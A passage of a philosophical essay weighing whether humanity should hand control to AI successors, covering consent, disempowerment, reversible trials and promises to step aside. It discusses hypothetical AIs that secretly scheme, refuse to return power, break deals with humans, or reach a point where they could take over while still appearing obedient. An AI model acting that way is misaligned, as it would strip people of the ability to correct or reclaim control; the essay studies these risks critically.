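Shiller calls replacement the good and decent thing for humans to do as a species. But humanity does not meet Collins's definition of a collective agent. It has no procedure that turns the views of 8.3 billion people into decisions, and people have not committed to following one. The United Nations is an organisation of states, and many of them ignore it when they disagree. Sutton's first premise is that nobody gives humanity a unified point of view. He uses it to argue that humanity cannot prevent succession, but it also implies that humanity cannot agree to succession.

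Some philosophers think that a group can share a duty without being an agent. Strangers on a beach who see a man drowning might have a duty to save him together, although they have never met and have no way of voting. Each can see what the group needs to do and work out their own part. Even if this is right, it could show at most that people share a duty to make sacrifices of their own. It would not give any of the strangers the right to sacrifice another to save the man.

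People could create a world government, which would make humanity more like an agent. If Collins is right, though, this government would have no prerogative to refuse a sacrifice, and if Ocampo is right, it would have to meet the obligations of its role before it could be heroic. Although it could decide for everyone, it would still need people's agreement before giving away their lives, just as existing governments do, because those lives would not be common property.

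Kulveit thinks that humans today have no moral right to make extinction-level decisions for all potential future humans. He allows that a much wiser and more capable humanity might one day choose to hand over to AI. But a wiser humanity would still be deciding for potential people, so being wiser does not solve the problem if those people must agree. Wiser people would be less likely to make an irreversible mistake, though, and they might also be able to ask everyone alive and understand the answers.

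A commenter on Kulveit's essay thought he had conceded too much, because successionists could say that they too favour a handover later, not now. The commenter also suspected that most opponents of succession would not want their descendants to dwindle away even if humans had become as intelligent as they could ever be.

### The hero of the story

Kulveit mainly asks why succession might appeal to people who build AI. Most of them know the argument that minds much more powerful than ours might not stay under our control, yet they are working to make AI more powerful. Nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story, so this is uncomfortable. It is also sad to think that machines will make one's talents obsolete, and frightening to think about catastrophe. The discomfort goes away if they believe that replacing humanity is a noble achievement, because they can then see themselves as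 heroes on the right side of history and believe the future will be good.

Kulveit expects beliefs that relieve this tension to spread whether or not they are true. People can build them from ideas they already hold, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to prejudice, and confidence that technology makes life better. He says he thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he spends most of the essay explaining its appeal.

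The account is plausible, though Kulveit offers no measurements to support it. He could test it by checking whether AI builders who worry most about the risks are more drawn to succession than those who worry least. One commenter on the essay suspected they are not. In the commenter's view, most successionists never feel the fear or sadness Kulveit describes, because they take it for granted that progress is good.

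Another commenter complained that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. They too can see themselves as heroes saving the world from a danger others ignore. Successionists already psychologise their opponents too. According to Slashdot, Lanier has heard AI researchers say that people who prefer humans to AI have caught a "mind virus".

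Explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it. A student may think an exam was unfair only because she failed it, and the exam may still have been unfair. If Kulveit is right, the fact that many clever people close to the technology believe in succession is weaker evidence for it, because they might believe in it even if it were a mistake. Critics still have to answer Shiller's argument about future generations and Shulman and Bostrom's about super-beneficiaries, neither of which depends on who believes it.

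People who would become heroes by replacing humanity should not have the final say on whether to do it, just as a judge must withdraw from a case about her brother's company even if she would have judged it fairly. Successionists might reply that everyone else is biased too, because they want to live. But wanting to live does not disqualify people from deciding whether to give up their own lives, any more than a woman's attachment to her kidney disqualifies her from deciding whether to donate it.

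## Handing over decisions while people live on

People could make way for AI successors and still live out their lives, have children, and keep their homes and friends. They would give up only control, by letting artificial minds make the decisions that shape the future. Because they would lose far less than Urmson's soldier, this is the least heroic way of stepping aside, and perhaps the hardest to justify refusing.

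### The case for letting AI decide

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks the best future for humanity is one in which humans are, in a sense, disempowered.

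He gives three reasons. First, engineers could make AIs as honest and compassionate as they liked, whereas evolution did not select people for being good. Second, AIs could become much cleverer than people, which would help with problems such as dividing up the resources of space without wasting them on competition. Third, AIs would be faster, and during a burst of technological progress a threat might need a response before any human committee could meet.

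He wants these AIs to work out for themselves what is right, and he dreads a future that preserves twenty-first-century morality. Earlier societies practised slavery and torture, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first without terrible moral errors. People might mistreat vast numbers of digital minds and ignore an AI that advised them to stop, just as many people who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it.

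Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world shaped by a compromise between reasonable moral views would be less than a tenth as good as one shaped by the correct view. A world that humans kept steering haphazardly would be less than a tenth as good as the compromise, and so less than 1 per cent as good as the best world. If a failed handover had no value, a 1 per cent chance of success would be enough to justify trying. But a failed handover could fill the universe with suffering, and if that were as bad as the best world is good, the chance of success would have to be above 50.5 per cent.

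### His conditions and his readers' objections

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only to AIs that met six conditions:

1. There is strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming.
2. They are good at moral philosophy and want to find the truth.
3. They remain willing to revise their values.
4. Their preferences are stable, and change only for good reasons.
5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions they would make.
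6. They have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then at making large decisions jointly with people.

He says today's AIs fail the fourth condition. Once AIs met all six, power might pass to them gradually as digital minds gained the vote and came to outnumber humans. Or people might make a deal to keep the solar system for themselves and let AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

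Nobody knows how to check the second condition. Bentham's Bulldog compares giving humans a veto over wiser AIs to letting a novice overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Anyone can see who won a chess game, but he concedes in a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, that the answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable. He had suggested asking professional philosophers to judge the AIs, but philosophers disagree about the questions he wants answered.

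A reader commenting at Forethought asked how anyone could trust an AI to value life when it has no body and does not risk extinction. Another replied that people's feelings about what is at stake are often biased. A judge without children can decide custody cases well, but she has at least loved and feared for someone. An AI with no experiences would know about love and fear only from descriptions.

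Another reader pointed out that states and companies can rewrite an AI's mind, which nobody can yet do to a human. If every digital mind could vote, a company could outvote 8.3 billion people by running more than 8.3 billion copies of a loyal AI. Bentham's Bulldog would require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, with outside investigators checking for collusion. He also says that AIs under a company's control would not be virtuous. The reader answered that a company could build virtuous AIs, wait until people had handed over power, and then change them. None of the six conditions rules this out, because an AI could meet all of them on the day of the handover and be changed later.

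The third condition also makes the deal over the solar system less secure. AIs that keep revising their values might conclude that turning the Earth into a computer would do more good. They might still honor the deal, just as people who change their political views still pay their debts, but humans could no longer force them to.

### What people would lose

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by what people can do for themselves, whereas many writers use "loss of control" for an AI that escapes its operators. On the paper's definition, someone is in control if she can set goals that she could plausibly attain, reliably attain them, and change them. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save his holiday by booking a later flight, but he loses the holiday if he cannot change his plan. An AI that obeyed people perfectly could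 therefore still take away their control, if nobody could ever alter its instructions.

Chin and colleagues think humanity as a whole can set goals, although these emerge from the arguments and habits of billions of people and no authority chooses them. They worry that an ideology such as successionism could persuade people to give this ability up, perhaps irreversibly. Humanity could lose control in this way without being a collective agent in Collins's sense, and even though it has no procedure for giving control away.

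Losing control does not always do harm. A reader at Forethought distinguished control over one's own life from control over society's biggest questions, and people can lose one while keeping the other. Most people already have almost no political power, but they still choose their work, friends and beliefs. They might even live more freely under a benevolent AI emperor. On this view, an ordinary person would give up very little by handing over her share in collective decisions, though a president would give up more.

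However, the size of a person's influence is a poor measure of how much it matters to her. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957, said he preferred dangerous self-government to peaceful servitude. Each Ghanaian voter gained only one vote among millions, but many cared about it intensely. People may likewise have a partial reason to want humans to decide their own future, even if none of them will ever make those decisions personally.

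*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) goes further and argues that no reward can compensate for a loss of autonomy. It recalls the defenders of slavery who said that food and shelter made up for lost freedom. But the paper uses "autonomy" to mean deciding how to live, what to believe and whom to love, and people could still do all of this while AIs set interest rates and negotiated treaties. Another reader at Forethought quoted the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi on a marsh pheasant that must walk a hundred steps for a drink, yet would not want to live like a king in a cage. The cage would take away the pheasant's control over its own life, which it had in the marsh without any say in who ruled there.

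The two kinds of control may be hard to separate in practice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) points out that states have always depended on their populations, which has limited how badly they could behave. A state that got its wealth and administration from AI could treat its citizens as a nuisance. People who had given up only their share in collective decisions might then be unable to protect their homes or their freedom either.

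Much also depends on whether people could take control back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so temporary delegation does not qualify. But a legal right to take control back may not be enough. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft by the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, compares people in this position to a child king who leaves everything to his grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war would learn more by studying the vizier.

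If AIs governed so well that people were better off overall, giving up control would not be a sacrifice. It would be like letting a surgeon decide how to operate. It would be a sacrifice only if people valued governing themselves more than what they gained from better government.

### A smaller loss and a stronger duty

Scheffler's prerogative lets a person multiply her own losses by some number M when deciding whether to make a sacrifice, so a smaller loss is harder to refuse. Suppose each person who stepped aside would produce two lives' worth of good. If a person would lose her life by stepping aside, refusing would forgo a net good of one life, and she could refuse as long as M was at least 1. If she would lose only her share in collective decisions, worth perhaps a hundredth of a life to her, refusing would forgo a net good of 1.99 lives, and she could refuse only if M was at least 199.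 For any M between 1 and 199, she would be free to keep her life but would have a duty to give up her share of control.

The danger described in *Gradual Disempowerment* weakens that duty. If there is a 5 per cent chance that losing collective control would later take away half of what makes her life good, her expected loss rises from 0.01 to 0.035. She could then refuse if M is at least about 56.

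A duty could also arise from the successors' own rights. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if digital minds become very numerous, people could prevent a handover only by denying them the vote. New Zealand's women were already entitled to the vote when men granted it in 1893, so most people don't regard those men as heroes who sacrificed half their power. If digital minds had the same entitlement, sharing power with them would be a duty too. But this argument applies only to minds that already exist, so it gives nobody a duty to create billions of new voters. It also doesn't require humans to give up their own share of power.

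Other people's consent would still matter, however small the loss. Even if a man has a duty to lend his neighbour a ladder, the neighbour may not take it from his shed without permission. Similarly, a woman can hand over her own share of control by always voting as an AI advises, but this gives her no right to hand over anyone else's.

Democracies transfer power without asking everyone. Britain joined the European Communities in 1973 and left their successor, the European Union, in 2020. In the late 1990s, Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, but kept the ability to take it back. People who dislike such transfers can campaign to reverse them, but a permanent handover to AI would remove that option. Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover to electing representatives, and notes that few people object to denying children the vote. But voters can dismiss their representatives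 and children can vote once they grow up, whereas humans under permanent AI rule would never regain power.

### A successor that may feel nothing

The case for stepping aside is much weaker if the successor has no experiences. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it has none. If it does have experiences, handing over control would be 100 units better than keeping it, because the successor would build a future full of flourishing minds. If it doesn't, handing over control would be 100 units worse, because the successor would fill the future with machines that felt nothing.

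People could hand over control irreversibly at once, or they could hand it over on trial, test the successor, and take control back if it failed. Suppose the trial loses 5 units through delay and extra work, whatever the result. The imperfect test in the table correctly fails 80 per cent of successors that lack conscious experience and wrongly fails 10 per cent of those that have it.

| Choice | If it has experiences (70%) | If it has none (30%) | Expected value |
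|---|---|---|---|
| Keep control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irreversible handover | +100 | −100 | +40 |
| Trial with a perfect test | +95 | −5 | +65 |
| Trial with an imperfect test | +85 | −25 | +52 |

The irreversible handover looks better than keeping control, but both trials are better still. They also demand less, because people could regain control. On Benn's definition, a supererogatory act must be at least as good as every permissible alternative that demands no more. If we judge acts by expected value, the irreversible handover is not supererogatory, even if people sincerely meant it as a gift.

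Even a poor test could justify a trial. If it never wrongly rejected a conscious successor, it would only need to detect a lack of experience more than one time in six. But there is no agreed test for consciousness, and an AI that learned from human writing could describe feelings whether or not it had any. A trial with an uninformative test would waste 5 units. A trial might more easily reveal cruelty or incompetence, which could be as disastrous as a lack of experience.

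Bentham's Bulldog argues that even if digital minds are unlikely to be sentient, people could make so many that nearly all expected future welfare would be theirs. This is a good reason to care how such minds are treated, but it also makes it more valuable to test whether the successor feels anything, since a mistake would be repeated across the universe.

In reply to the worry about irreversibility, he says that leaving power with humans can be irreversible too, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. But he agrees that an early handover should be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. One reader asked an AI to criticise his essay, and its answer included the good objection that no legal process could force vastly more intelligent AIs to give up power. If there were only an even chance that people could take control back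 after a perfect test, the trial's expected value would fall from 65 to 50.

People might also pass the point of no return without noticing. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes letting AIs make decisions from trusting them, which means putting them in a position to take over if they chose. In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, AIs pass that point around September 2027, but for months afterwards politicians and company bosses keep giving orders, which the AIs obey. The forecasters expect powerful people to trust AIs too early, and then to keep humans in charge of decisions for too long. If a trial began after that point, people could end it only if the AIs let them.

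### When courage becomes recklessness

If the successor turned out to have experiences, the irreversible handover would have been 5 units better than the trial with a perfect test, but it would still have been the worse choice at the time. We judge heroes by what they had good reason to believe, so a bad gamble isn't heroic even if it turns out well. A soldier who falls on a grenade is still a hero if it turns out to be a dud. A surgeon who operates while drunk and happens to save his patient has done some good, but nobody should admire him for it.

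Danger alone does not make an act reckless. When Wesley Autrey jumped onto the subway tracks to save a man who had fallen, he had seconds to act and no safer option. If a guard had been about to stop the train, jumping would have been foolish. Similarly, handing over control to AI irreversibly is reckless if people have time for a trial that would greatly reduce the risk.

People might not have time for a trial. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a scenario in which an arms race is so close to war that trusting AIs is the least bad option. One commenter on the draft thought this could be right even if there was a serious chance that the AIs were scheming. The author agreed that the alternatives might be worse but urged people not to treat such a gamble as normal. In the example, if a war during the trial meant a loss of 100 units, a trial with a perfect test would still be better than an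 immediate handover unless the chance of war was above 25 per cent. Anyone racing to build AI has a motive to exaggerate that chance, since a high risk of war would excuse skipping the test.

It also matters who is exposed to the risk, because people may take some risks themselves that they may not impose on others. A woman who lets an untested AI run her own finances may be brave or merely foolish, but a president who lets it run the country's defences risks millions of other people's lives and needs much stronger evidence.

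### Promises to step aside later

People might promise to hand over control once a successor passes its tests. A promise can turn an optional act into a duty, so they would then owe the handover, and the generous act would have been making the promise. On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein discussed whether people should be able to reverse a handover or should "tie ourselves to the mast". In Homer's story, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But he binds only himself, and the sailors untie him when the danger has passed.

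A promise also needs someone to receive it. If the successors do not exist yet, people have only made a resolution, which they may reconsider together. If the successors exist and accept the promise, they can hold people to it or release them. In the worked example, there is a 30 per cent chance that no one is there to be wronged if people break the promise. We keep promises to companies, which feel nothing, but breaking those promises usually hurts the people behind the companies.

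Some promises do not bind even the people who made them. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can sell himself into slavery, because the freedom to make contracts cannot include the freedom to give up freedom. His argument would apply to a promise to let AIs run every part of one's life, but not to a promise to give up one's vote, since people without a vote can still live much as they choose. Even the promise to give up one's vote would lapse if the successor had lied to obtain it, or if people had promised to hand over to a conscious being and the successor turned out not to be conscious.

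People who promised to hand over control in a hundred years would give up very little, because almost all of them would be dead by then. The people who had to give up control would not have made the promise. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that laws and public debts should lapse after nineteen years. *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggests that AIs could permanently enforce agreements between countries, because humans cannot trust one another to keep their word. AIs could also enforce a promise to step aside after everyone who made it had died, but enforcement would not by itself give the people then alive a duty to keep it.

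Few countries have followed Jefferson's advice, and later generations do inherit some obligations. In 1835 the British government borrowed money to compensate slave owners after abolition, and taxpayers finished repaying the debt in 2015. If AIs had worked for people for a century because they expected to receive control at the end, the people then alive would have benefited from that work and might owe the AIs a great deal, such as energy, money or a share of political power. But they would not owe the AIs permanent control, just as British taxpayers in 2015 would not have been bound by an 1835 sale of their right to govern themselves.
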